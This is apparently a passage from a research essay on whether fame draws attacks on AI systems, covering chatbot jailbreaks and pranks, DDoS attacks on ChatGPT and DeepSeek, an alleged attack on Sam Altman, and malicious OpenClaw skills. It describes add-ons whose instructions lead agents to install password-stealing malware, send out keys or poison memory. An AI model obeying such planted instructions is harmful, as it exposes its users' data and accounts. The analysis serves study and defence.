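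Ordinary chat logs include jailbreak attempts that nobody chose to publish. *WildTeaming at Scale* found 5,700 distinct clusters of jailbreak tactics in conversations with users who had not been told to break the model. Such attempts seem to take little skill. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts overlap substantially in complexity with normal conversations, even in data from hacker gatherings. That study identified jailbreaks by how toxic the conversation was, so it would have missed polite, ingenious ones.

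The public communities grew quickly and then became harder to observe. The Reddit group r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and more than 229,000 when Reddit banned it in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). Many of its users moved to Discord. X announced terms that would forbid jailbreaking from January 2026. Membership is a poor measure of attack pressure because many members only read. In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) monitored several platforms with automated tools and ended up with only 198 distinct attacks from the first five months of 2025.

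Researchers disagree about how much an attack on a famous model threatens other models. Shen and colleagues found that the best jailbreaks written for ChatGPT also worked on models from other developers more than 90% of the time. Gasmi and colleagues tested theirs on nine commercial models and found that they carried over only to a limited extent. Two years of changes to the models may explain some of the difference.

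### When the name makes the joke

Internet users were attacking a famous company's chatbot long before ChatGPT. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter. Users of 4chan and Twitter deliberately got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack. The users' reward was seeing Microsoft's own account praise Hitler, as they stood to gain no money or data.

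Microsoft already had a chatbot similar to Tay in China, XiaoIce, with around 40 million users and no comparable scandal. This suggests that a well-known developer and many users aren't enough to provoke this kind of attack, though China and the United States differed in many ways, including what people could safely say online. Tay's attackers also had an audience, because strangers could watch the results as they happened.

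In December 2023 a car shopper noticed that a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a website chatbot that ran on ChatGPT, and he got it to write computer code. He posted the result, and others joined in. One of them got the chatbot to agree to sell him a large SUV for one dollar. The dealership did not honour the offer, but millions of people saw his screenshot.

Few people outside Watsonville had heard of this dealership, so its own fame can't explain the attack. The attack made it famous, which drew more attackers. In the simple model of attack pressure, visibility v raises the number of directed attacks D(v), but here a single attack also raised v. An obscure deployer can therefore go from almost no directed attacks to a great many in an afternoon. The dealership's website had two famous names on it, Chevrolet and ChatGPT, which helped the joke because readers knew roughly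 what a Chevrolet costs and many had used ChatGPT.

The following month, a British customer of the delivery firm DPD couldn't find out from its chatbot where his parcel was, then got it to swear and write a poem about how useless the company was. His post drew hundreds of thousands of views within a day, and DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot. DPD is not known for AI, but many people in Britain know it from its deliveries. When an attacker wants to amuse the public, a company's familiar brand can matter more than its reputation in AI, especially if people have a grievance against it. But the customer's first motive was frustration, which any deployer with unhappy customers can provoke.

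The audience for these attacks can be small. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of 609 prompts from conversations that users of a Korean social chatbot had posted on a Korean forum. Many of these users were testing the chatbot or playing games with it, and some were trying to start sexual conversations. The other forum members recognised the chatbot, though most people outside Korea would not have.

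These cases can't show how often such attacks happen. They became well known because the screenshots were funny, partly because of the brands in them. People may have played the same tricks on hundreds of unknown firms' chatbots and got a few dozen views. But this difference in attention is part of what draws people who want an audience to famous chatbots. They can see which screenshots spread, and they will choose their next targets accordingly.

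### Racing to break new models

Prominent jailbreakers compete to break new models first, so a famous developer can expect attacks on release day. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. California time on 13 May 2024. VentureBeat reported that by 2:29 p.m. someone calling himself Pliny the Prompter had posted a jailbreak for it on X. He also goes by Pliny the Liberator and has become probably the best-known jailbreaker. Inie and colleagues had already seen public demonstrations appear within hours of each big technology company's releases.

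Companies also attack famous chatbots for reputation. Slashdot's *Red Teams Jailbreak GPT-5 With Ease, Warn It's 'Nearly Unusable' For Enterprise* quotes a report that researchers at the security firm NeuralTrust broke xAI's Grok-4 in two days and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 24 hours. Another firm, SPLX, published its own criticisms of GPT-5 at almost the same time. Both firms sell AI security, and a finding about a model that is in the news is good advertising. Reputation therefore has commercial value here, which makes it harder to distinguish attackers who want attention from those who want money.

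A fast break is not necessarily a sign of a weak model. Suppose that n people start at once, that they work independently, and that each would need T hours on average to succeed, with the same chance of success in every hour. The average time until somebody succeeds is then

T / n

If 1,000 people try to break a chatbot and the first success comes after four hours, a typical person working alone would need about 4,000 hours. An obscure model with the same defences and only one attacker might last for months. But attackers copy from one another and differ enormously in skill, so their number probably matters less than in this example. The difference may be that a famous release attracts the few dozen people who are really good at breaking chatbots, while an obscure one doesn't.

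The timing isn't clear evidence that fame attracts attackers either, because a major release is also a new system with untested defences, and millions of people gain access to it on the same day. Separating these influences would require measuring how quickly people attack equally new and accessible models from unknown developers. No such comparison seems to exist, and people rarely boast about breaking obscure models, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that those models are attacked less.

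Contests are even less useful for this purpose, because the organisers choose the target. In HackAPrompt, a global competition that Inie and colleagues describe, contestants almost always had to make a model print a set phrase announcing that they had beaten it. The phrase was worthless in itself but people still competed, so organisers can evidently create a reason to attack a system whether or not it is famous. Contest attempts also have the owner's or organiser's permission, so they shouldn't be counted as hostile.

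The competition for credit makes claims of success less reliable too. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported later that month that people had bypassed the restriction within days. Pliny had announced a bypass soon after the launch, but VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* reports that Anthropic said his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. Jailbreakers gain by announcing success early and developers gain by denying it, so a count of announced jailbreaks of famous models may include some that would fail a careful check.

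A different report about the same model had much larger consequences. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the US government had found a jailbreak while testing Fable 5, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. The government ordered Fable 5 and its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5, disabled worldwide. Sacks's account is the administration's side of a dispute, and the partner was a tester with no evident interest in public recognition. But the episode gives people who have a political or commercial quarrel with a leading developer a reason to look for jailbreaks, one that has little to do with fun.

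## Political attacks on OpenAI

People who have a political quarrel with an AI company can attack its services or executives instead of its model. In November 2023 a group called Anonymous Sudan claimed to have knocked ChatGPT offline, partly because of OpenAI's alleged support for Israel. In April 2026, according to US prosecutors, a man who feared that AI would wipe out humanity tried to kill Sam Altman. Both cases include written reasons, which most attackers never give. Fame isn't among those reasons, but some of them would make little sense if OpenAI weren't well known.

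### The ChatGPT outage of November 2023

ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, through which other companies' software uses its models, began having partial outages on 7 November 2023, and a major outage followed the next day. The first explanation was exceptionally high demand, according to *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT suffered DDoS attack* (2023), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. This was plausible because OpenAI had just launched a new model, GPT-4 Turbo. But late on 8 November OpenAI reported "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", in a statement quoted in Kovacs's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*. The quoted words don't name an attacker. Service was back to normal on 9 November.

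Anonymous Sudan used the messaging service Telegram to claim responsibility for the attack on ChatGPT and give four reasons, which The CyberWire's *Anonymous Sudan claims attacks on ChatGPT and Cloudflare* (2023) reproduces. The group objected to OpenAI's "cooperation" with Israel, citing Altman's meetings with Israeli officials and his interest in investing there. It also objected to the use of AI in weapons and by intelligence agencies such as Israel's Mossad, and said ChatGPT was biased towards Israel and against Palestine. Its fourth reason was that "OpenAI is an American company, and we still are targeting any American company".

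A claim like this is weak evidence even of who carried out the attack, since anyone could see that ChatGPT was down. As proof, the group usually linked to Check Host, a public service that reports whether a website is working but not who caused an outage. The group also had a reason to exaggerate, because it sold attacks to customers.

The claim is even weaker evidence of motive, and many observers at the time didn't believe it. The CyberWire called the group a Kremlin front posing as Islamists, and Kovacs wrote that the group did not appear to have any ties to Sudan.

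In December the group made another claim against OpenAI, taking credit for an outage of about 40 minutes, Axios reported in *Anonymous Sudan hacking group sets sights on ChatGPT*. The group promised to continue until OpenAI fired Tal Broda, its head of research platform, who had posted in support of Israel. OpenAI confirmed the outage but didn't respond when Axios asked about the group's claims.

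### The criminal case against Anonymous Sudan

In October 2024 the US government unsealed charges against Ahmed Salah Yousif Omer, 22, and Alaa Salah Yusuuf Omer, 27. According to Krebs on Security (2024), investigators described them as two brothers in Sudan who led the group. The security firm CrowdStrike considered the indictment strong evidence that no government was behind the attacks. If the charges are true, the experts who dismissed the group's name as a disguise were mistaken.

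In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors allege that the attack on ChatGPT ran through the group's own server. This is much more specific than a boast on Telegram, but it is still an allegation. The attack on OpenAI is part of the conspiracy charge, which lists 145 acts. The additional charges of damaging computers concern Microsoft, the games company Riot Games and the Cedars-Sinai hospital in Los Angeles. A jury could therefore convict on every count without deciding who attacked OpenAI.

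The *Washington Post* reported the brothers' arrest in March 2024, but the Justice Department would not later say whether it had them in custody, according to The Record. No plea, trial or verdict appears to have been reported since.

Prosecutors described both political and commercial motives. Martin Estrada, then the US attorney in Los Angeles, said the group had a "Sudanese nationalist ideology" and chose its wide range of targets for political reasons, according to Insurance Journal (2024). CBS News reported from the same press conference that the group charged customers $600 or less for major attacks. CrowdStrike thought the attacks on large technology companies were more likely meant to get attention.

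The messages that the U.S. Department of Justice collected support all of these motives. On 11 November 2023, three days after the major ChatGPT outage, the group offered its attack service for $100 a day or $1,700 for 30 days. It had been advertising since February, so the timing may be a coincidence. But the next day it offered, for $5,000, a way past the protection of Cloudflare, a company that defends websites against DDoS attacks. It had attacked Cloudflare itself on 9 November, and a successful attack on such a company is good advertising.

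The group also tried extortion. It asked Microsoft for $1 million to stop an attack and offered to negotiate a price with Archive of Our Own, a non-profit site for fan fiction. Prosecutors don't allege that it demanded money from OpenAI.

Anonymous Sudan wanted OpenAI to acknowledge the attack. On the day of the major outage, it told the company to learn from Microsoft and wrote that "we will force you to admit it's a DDoS attack". After an attack on an internet provider in Chad, one member allegedly posed as a journalist in an email to NetBlocks, a company that monitors internet outages, naming Anonymous Sudan as the cause and asking for a report. This suggests that the group wanted more than to punish its enemies. But its desire for credit doesn't show that its politics were fake, because publicity also helps a political campaign.

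### Why the group chose ChatGPT

The group could have cited nationality and the military use of AI as reasons to attack thousands of other companies. Its other reasons for attacking OpenAI depended on publicity. It cited Reuters for Altman's meetings with Israeli officials and Twitter for ChatGPT's supposed bias. The head of an unknown company could meet the same officials, and its chatbot could give the same answers, without the group finding out.

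Most of the group's other targets at the time were also household names. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the group attacked CNN, the *Washington Post*, the Associated Press, Yahoo News and the retailer Target in the eleven days before the ChatGPT outage. The retailer has little to do with Sudan or Gaza, but people around the world recognise it as American. ChatGPT could have served as a similar American symbol, and its users would notice an outage at once.

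But fame alone was not enough to draw an attack. ChatGPT was already famous when Anonymous Sudan appeared in January 2023, and the group attacked Microsoft that June. Prosecutors allege no attack on OpenAI until November, a month after Hamas attacked Israel and war began in Gaza. The group seems to have needed an event that connected ChatGPT with its cause, although the launch of GPT-4 Turbo may also have drawn its attention. In the model of attack pressure, directed attacks D(v) can therefore jump even if visibility v does not change.

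The group also had less famous targets. It attacked Falconfeeds, a threat-intelligence company little known outside the security business, and allegedly defaced a government website in Nyeri, Kenya.

ChatGPT and xAI's Grok are the only AI services that prosecutors name as targets, but this is weak evidence that the group left obscure AI companies alone. CyberScoop reports 35,000 attacks using the group's tool, while prosecutors say the group publicly took credit for hundreds. Even 1,000 would be less than 3% of the total, although one announcement may have covered many attacks. Customers presumably chose targets for their own reasons, and someone with a grudge against a small company could afford $100. An AI start-up could therefore have been attacked without appearing in the news or the charges.

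### The firebombing of April 2026

FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges in *Criminal Complaint* that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco property at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m., Moreno-Gama allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, kerosene and a lighter.

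They also found a three-part document that he had apparently written. According to Villalobos, he wrote in the first part, "Your Last Warning", that he had "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and listed names and addresses of people who appeared to be chief executives and board members of AI companies, and investors. He then discussed the danger of AI and "our impending extinction", and ended with a letter to Altman in case Altman survived. The U.S. Attorney's Office added in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had called on others to join his movement.

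If the document is authentic, it is better evidence of motive than Anonymous Sudan's posts. It allows for Altman being either dead or alive, which suggests that the writer did not yet know the outcome and so did not invent a reason afterwards. But the document is known mainly through the prosecution's summary, and Villalobos states that the affidavit omits facts that weren't needed to justify an arrest.

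The prosecution and defense disagree about how much politics explains the attack. In Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the accused man was carrying out "what he believed his mission to be" and that there was no evidence of mental illness. His public defender blamed "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

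The defence's account had gained some support by July. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that the court heard the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces ordinary prosecution with treatment. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis but that the defence was not seeking diversion for now.

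Newsday (2026) reported that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives and possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal term that here covers the Molotov cocktail. Federal prosecutors said they would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

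In June, police suspected that the man accused of the OpenAI firebomb attack might have had help, and they were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July, a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August, but there appear to be no public reports of what happened there. The claims about what he did and why are still allegations.

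### Why Altman

Moreno-Gama had a list of addresses, so having Altman's doesn't explain why he allegedly chose to firebomb that house. Altman's fame is an obvious explanation. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the economist Aleksandar Tomic calling him "kind of the face of AI." The *New Yorker* had also published a long investigation of Altman days before the attack (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026, *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*), but nobody has shown that Moreno-Gama read it.

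Another explanation is OpenAI's importance. Someone who believes that AI companies are about to cause human extinction has a reason to attack a leading developer even if the public has never heard of it. The list of board members and investors fits this explanation better than it fits a search for famous victims, because most people couldn't name any investor in an AI company. Altman is both famous and powerful, so his case fits both explanations.

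Altman's fame may also have mattered because an attack on him was certain to make the news, which would be useful to someone calling on others to join him. However, the only people prosecutors say he sent the document to were at his former college, so he made little effort to publicise it himself. If psychosis drove him to violence, that would still leave open why he chose Altman, a stranger he could have targeted only if he had heard of him.

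Political violence over AI has also reached someone with no national profile, though he was known to support a local project. In the same month, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note reading "no data centers".

Two days after the firebombing of Altman's home, two people allegedly shot at the house from a car. It was unclear whether they were targeting him, and nobody had established a motive, so the shooting may not have been another attack on AI.

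### Attacks on the company and on its AI

Neither Anonymous Sudan nor Moreno-Gama is alleged to have tried to make ChatGPT misbehave. The firebombing was a reason to protect OpenAI's staff and buildings, but it is not evidence of whether the model would resist a jailbreak. It would have endangered the AI system only if the attacker had reached important machines or forced someone to give him access, and prosecutors allege neither.

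The DDoS attack affected the system only by making it unavailable. Axios judged it unlikely that the group was breaching OpenAI's internal networks. A model that refused every harmful request would have gone offline just as quickly, because defending against a flood of traffic takes filtering and spare capacity. The group also complained that ChatGPT was politically biased, but it responded by attacking the servers and demanding that OpenAI change the answers, rather than by manipulating the model.

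The outage also reached deployers the group had probably never heard of. OpenAI's API went down along with ChatGPT, so any small company's chatbot that depended on the API could have stopped working too. The birdwatching club's bot might attract no political attacks itself but still go offline because its supplier's fame attracts them.

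## Attacks on DeepSeek as it became famous

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models and runs its own chatbot, was little known outside the AI industry at the start of January 2025. By the end of the month, its app was the most popular free app in the US App Store. Security firms recorded attacks on it throughout the month, so one can compare the attacks before and after it became famous. This is close to a natural experiment, because events, rather than a researcher, changed one condition, the company's fame. The Anonymous Sudan case doesn't allow this comparison because ChatGPT was already a household name when the group attacked it.

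### January 2025, day by day

DeepSeek began attracting industry attention in December 2024, when it released a model that it described as equal to American ones, according to AP's *Chinese tech startup DeepSeek says it was hit with 'large-scale malicious attacks'*. Its phone app came out on 10 January, according to Dawn's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025), and had passed a million downloads two weeks later, Ariel (2025) estimated in *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*. On 20 January the company released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's o1 and cost much less. Over the next week, DeepSeek's Google Trends score, which measures search interest against a peak of 100, rose from 2 to 100, Economy Middle East reported.

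Nearly everything known about the attacks comes from Chinese security firms. XLab, part of Qi An Xin, gave its findings to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, which published them in *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) and, a day later, *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). In *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), NSFOCUS, which sells DDoS protection, listed the waves of attacks it had detected.

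The attackers used several methods. In an HTTP proxy attack, the attacker sends web requests through many intermediary computers so that they look like visits from ordinary users. In a reflection attack, the attacker sends small requests to other people's servers under the victim's address, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. In password guessing, or "brute force", a program tries one password after another until it gets in. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices, such as home routers and cameras, that flood a target on their controller's command.

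| January 2025 | DeepSeek's fame | Attacks (Beijing time) |
|---|---|---|
| 3–13 | Known in the AI industry; app comes out on the 10th | Suspected HTTP proxy attacks on five days |
| 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Reflection attack on the chatbot at 11:21 p.m. |
| 22–26 | A million downloads by the 24th; second in the US App Store on the 26th | Reflection attacks daily, with large waves on the 25th and 26th |
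| 27 | Top free app in the US App Store | Another wave against the API; HTTP proxy attacks become the main method |
| 28 | The White House calls DeepSeek a wake-up call for American AI | Attacks peak between 3 and 4 a.m.; password guessing begins |
| 30 | Still ahead of ChatGPT in the App Store | Two botnets join; attack commands exceed those of the 28th more than a hundredfold |

The early part of this record is the least reliable. XLab called the attacks of 3–13 January only "suspected". In its first account, XLab said that proxy attacks came before reflection attacks, but in its second it said they came after. A third Chinese firm, 360, supported the first account in *多位网络安全专家接受《环球时报》专访*, Guo and Ma's interviews with security experts.

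### Whether fame caused the rise

Most of these attacks were clearly aimed at DeepSeek, so a general rise in untargeted attacks can't explain them. They hit the addresses of its chatbot and API, and they followed when the company moved its services to a new address on 28 January.

Popular fame can't explain the earliest attacks, though, because they began more than three weeks before the app reached number one. The first wave that NSFOCUS reported came on the night of R1's release, when search interest was a fiftieth of what it would be a week later. Fame among specialists may have been enough to attract attackers, who could have been reading about DeepSeek since December.

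The attacks of early January may also have been routine. *One Year of DDoS Attacks Against a Cloud Provider* (2022) reports more than three million attacks on customers of the French company OVHcloud in 2021, with about 10% of customers attacked several times a month. Five suspected attack days in two weeks would be normal for a company attacked that often, and DeepSeek may have been one long before anyone was watching.

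The later rise looks much steeper in XLab's figures than in NSFOCUS's. NSFOCUS recorded one wave on 20 January, two on the 25th, one each on the 26th and 27th, and two start times on the 28th. That is more activity than before R1, but not dramatically more. XLab reported a hundredfold increase between 28 and 30 January in the commands that controllers send to their botnets. It had not yet seen a botnet take part on the 28th, so much of the increase may reflect a switch to botnets, and it doesn't mean that DeepSeek received a hundred times as much traffic. The attacks did get worse on the 30th, because 360 also saw commands multiply within three hours and reported that DeepSeek had to add another address.

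Proxy attacks are difficult to count for a different reason. They imitate ordinary users, and XLab inferred them from a large number of proxy requests to DeepSeek. But many people use proxies for innocent reasons, and more of them will do so when a chatbot becomes popular. XLab took the peak on 28 January, between 2 and 3 p.m. in New York, as a sign that the attacks crossed borders. Many Americans were also awake then and curious about the app that had just overtaken ChatGPT, so some of that traffic may have been legitimate.

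XLab, NSFOCUS and 360 sell security, so they had something to gain from a dramatic story, and several of their experts presented the attacks as part of a foreign campaign against Chinese technology. That is no reason to dismiss their measurements, which agree on the main dates, but no firm outside China seems to have published comparable data. TechTarget's *DeepSeek claims 'malicious attacks' disrupting AI service* reports that Cloudflare, which protects many AI companies, said it had no specific insight into DeepSeek. DeepSeek never said what kind of attack it had suffered.

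Even perfect attack counts would not show whether fame itself attracted the attackers, because much else about DeepSeek changed in January 2025. It had a new app and a new model, far more users whose data someone could steal, and technology that competitors and governments suddenly had reason to want. Any of these could have attracted attackers, and there is no equally good but obscure model from that month to compare it with. Directed attacks probably rose as DeepSeek became important, but the record doesn't show how much of the rise was due to its fame.

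### Why the outages are a poor measure of the attacks

On 27 January, DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for problems on its service and limited new registrations. The security company Trend Micro told TechTarget that the cause could be a DDoS attack or simply a surge of users. The app's downloads had more than doubled over the weekend, to about 2.6 million, and SBS's *What is DeepSeek?* reported that Monday's outages were the longest in about 90 days. Pandagle's *Chinese AI Giant DeepSeek Hit by Cyber Attack Impacting Registrations* reported that DeepSeek's web service had also gone down on 14 January. XLab listed no attack that day.

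The two causes add up. If a service can handle C requests a second and its real users send L, an attacker has to supply only

C − L

to overload it. Say the service can handle 1,000. With 300 genuine requests a second, the attacker needs 700 more. With 950, he needs 50, and an attack a fourteenth of the size now does the job. Antiy's *Analysis of Botnet Samples Related to Attacks on Deepseek*, a technical report from another Chinese security firm, describes DeepSeek's servers as running close to their limit after it became popular worldwide. AI services are easy to push over that limit because every answer takes a lot of computing, and Antiy warns that an attacker can write prompts that take several times as much as usual.

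Sudden fame can thus make an attack more likely to succeed even if the number of attempts stays the same. The effect ends once the company buys enough servers, but because of it, people who heard about DeepSeek's outages could easily overestimate how heavily it was attacked.

### Who attacked, and for whom

NSFOCUS concluded that a professional team had carefully planned the attacks, partly because the attackers followed DeepSeek to its new address. This is weak evidence, since anyone can look up the address behind a domain name, and the next wave that NSFOCUS recorded came about 13 hours after DeepSeek's announcement. The sources of the traffic don't show where the attackers were either. The largest shares in NSFOCUS's data came from the United States (20%), Britain (17%) and Australia (9%), but in a reflection attack, the traffic comes from servers that the attacker has tricked into replying,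 and the attacker can be anywhere.

The password guessing may not have been part of a campaign against China. It began at 3 a.m. on 28 January, about three hours after DeepSeek's announcement, when the company was restricting registration by people without Chinese phone numbers. All the addresses involved were American, but half were exits of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location. XLab suggested that the guessing was connected with the restriction. If so, some of the guessers may only have wanted to use the chatbot, and tried to get into other people's accounts because they could no longer sign up.

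HailBot and RapperBot, the botnets that joined on 30 January, were for hire. XLab's expert was sure that someone had paid for their services, and each botnet was already attacking more than 100 targets on an average day. Their operators therefore need not have cared about DeepSeek, and the skill of the attack is evidence more about the operators than about the customer who hired them.

Xiao Xinguang, Antiy's chairman, nevertheless told Guo and Ma that the attacks had a clear political background. HailBot prints "hail china mainland" when it runs, which Xiao read as a clumsy attempt by enemies of China to frame the country. Early copies of RapperBot contained a link to an American rap video, and Xiao inferred that its makers had some American cultural background. His guess about RapperBot turned out to be a good one. But both botnets were in use well before DeepSeek became famous, so no one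 can tell from their code who paid for an attack in January 2025.

Chinese experts also compared the case with *Black Myth: Wukong*, a Chinese video game. XLab's post *Botnets never die* (APNIC, 2025) describes how, in August 2024, a botnet attacked the platforms distributing the game, hitting hundreds of servers in 13 regions during peak playing hours. Attacks on two successful Chinese products are consistent with a political campaign, but equally consistent with attackers choosing whatever is in the news. The comparison also leaves out Chinese successes that nobody attacked.

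In August 2025, US investigators arrested Ethan Foltz, a 22-year-old in Oregon. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), citing the criminal complaint, reported that he admitted building and running RapperBot and sharing the profits with a partner he knew only as "Slaykings". The pair's most frequent and lucrative customers were extortionists who threatened online businesses, including many Chinese gambling operations. From April to early August that year, RapperBot carried out more than 370,000 attacks on 18,000 victims, most of whom can't have been famous.

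The operators preferred to avoid famous targets. After a rival botnet attacked the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs, Slaykings remarked that "you just get a lot of problems for zero money". They limited most customers to attacks of 60 seconds, partly to avoid notice. RapperBot was also implicated in the attack that disrupted X in March 2025, and Foltz told the authorities that he had suspended the customers responsible, according to Complex's *Oregon Man, 22, Accused of Massive 'Rapper Bot' Cyber Attacks*. Foltz was under arrest and had good reason to claim this. Still, the private messages support the point that attacking a well-known victim draws police and journalists, which is a problem for a criminal who wants a steady income. Fame may deter some attackers who are motivated by money while attracting others.

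None of this establishes who wanted DeepSeek offline. In its coverage of the arrest, The Hacker News (2025) linked RapperBot to the attack on DeepSeek, but the prosecutors did not. Their announcement, *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, mentions a US government network, a social media platform and many American technology companies. Foltz admitted wiping the botnet's logs about once a week, so the record of who placed an order in January is probably gone. In November, NSFOCUS (2025) summarised a longer analysis of the attackers' tools and the two botnets, without naming a culprit. Lookout Eugene-Springfield reported that Foltz signed an agreement on 21 August 2026 to plead guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, but had not yet entered the plea before a judge.

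No ransom demand to DeepSeek is public, though extortion would fit RapperBot's usual business, and a company whose outages were making world news might well have paid to end them. No group appears to have claimed the attacks either, which is some evidence that the attackers did not want credit. This case therefore does not test the prediction that sudden fame attracts attackers with no financial motive.

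### The researchers who came looking

The clearest evidence that fame led someone to probe DeepSeek comes from Wiz, a cloud security company whose researchers meant it no harm. Wiz said they set out to examine DeepSeek's defences as it "made waves" in AI. They listed about 30 of its internet addresses, most of them harmless, such as the chatbot and a status page. Then they checked for connections other than the usual web ones, and within minutes found a database that anyone could open without a password.

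The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. A visitor could have taken full control of it and perhaps copied files from the server. Wiz's researchers report that they only listed what was there. They told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database, and they then published their findings. Wiz sells protection against this sort of mistake, so it had the same commercial reason to pick a famous target as the firms that raced to break GPT-5.

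DeepSeek's fame probably got this flaw fixed sooner, because Wiz would have had no reason to examine an obscure start-up that made the same mistake. Such a start-up would have faced the same risk from untargeted scans. The logs went back to 6 January, so DeepSeek's database may have been open for about three weeks, and it is not publicly known whether anyone malicious found it before Wiz did.

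## Two hobby projects that suddenly became famous

OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, was one programmer's hobby project when it became famous in late January 2026. Within days, criminals were using its name and its add-ons to steal from its users. In February another programmer, Fernando Irarrázaval, dared strangers to get a secret out of his OpenClaw assistant, and 4,000 emails arrived in three days. Neither project was a business or held much worth stealing, whereas DeepSeek already had valuable technology when the public discovered it. These two cases therefore come closer to showing how fame alone affects attacks.

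### OpenClaw's rise and the theft of its name

According to *OpenClaw and Moltbook* (Binns, 2026), Peter Steinberger built the OpenClaw agent as a "weekend project" and released it in November 2025. Users give it orders through apps such as WhatsApp, and it can manage their files, email and calendar or shop online for them. A language model such as Claude decides what it does.

Few people noticed the project for two months. Fortune (2026) reported that by early February it had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and had drawn 2 million visitors in one week. A star works like a public bookmark, so the total is a fair measure of visibility among programmers. The total had reached 196,000 by mid-February, when Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI (Willison, 2026).

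Steinberger first called the agent Clawdbot, but Anthropic objected because the name sounded like Claude. In late January he changed it to Moltbot, and three days later to OpenClaw. *OpenClaw*, a written summary of his interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, describes how cryptocurrency speculators took his old account names while he was renaming the accounts. He had two browser windows open, one to give up an old name and one to claim it again, and the speculators took the names in the five seconds he needed to move the mouse between them. They used his former Twitter and GitHub accounts to spread malware, and the Twitter account also to promote digital coins.

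Scammers also launched a fake cryptocurrency called $CLAWD. Binns reports that people who thought they were buying into the project pushed the coin's total value to $16 million. Steinberger then said publicly that it was a scam and that he would never issue a coin. The price collapsed, and the scammers kept millions.

These thieves wanted to make money from the projects' fame. An abandoned account name is worth taking only if people recognise it, and nobody would have bought a coin named after the birdwatching club's bot. Value and visibility were therefore nearly the same thing here, though they are separate in most of the other cases.

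### Malicious add-ons

OpenClaw users can install add-ons, called skills, from a public registry named ClawHub. Each add-on is a folder of written instructions for the agent, sometimes with scripts for it to run. At first anyone could publish one, apparently without any security check. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the earliest malicious add-on it found to 27 January. It posed as a trading bot for Polymarket, a betting site that uses cryptocurrency. A much larger wave followed between 31 January and 2 February.

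According to Koi (2026), a security company that audited the whole registry, the attackers usually claimed in an add-on's instructions that it needed another program to work. Windows users had to download a zip file, password-protected so that antivirus software couldn't scan its contents. Mac users had to paste in a line of code that fetched a program from the attackers' server. That program was usually Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

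The add-ons themselves contained hardly any code. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes one that posed as a Yahoo Finance tool, and none of the antivirus programs VirusTotal ran on it detected a threat. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers admitted they couldn't review so many submissions in time.

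The disguises suggest which users the criminals most wanted to reach. In Koi's breakdown, nearly half of the malicious add-ons posed as tools for cryptocurrency or Polymarket. Another 57 posed as YouTube tools, which would attract almost anyone, but they led to the same kind of malware. A few add-ons worked differently. Two contained hidden code that gave the attacker full control of the computer, and a supposed weather tool sent the agent's file of passwords and keys to a stranger. *ClawdPwned*, an academic audit of the registry, found one that planted the attacker's content in the agent's memory. Its purpose is less obvious, but there is little sign of people attacking OpenClaw's users for amusement or a political cause.

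### How many add-ons, and how many attackers

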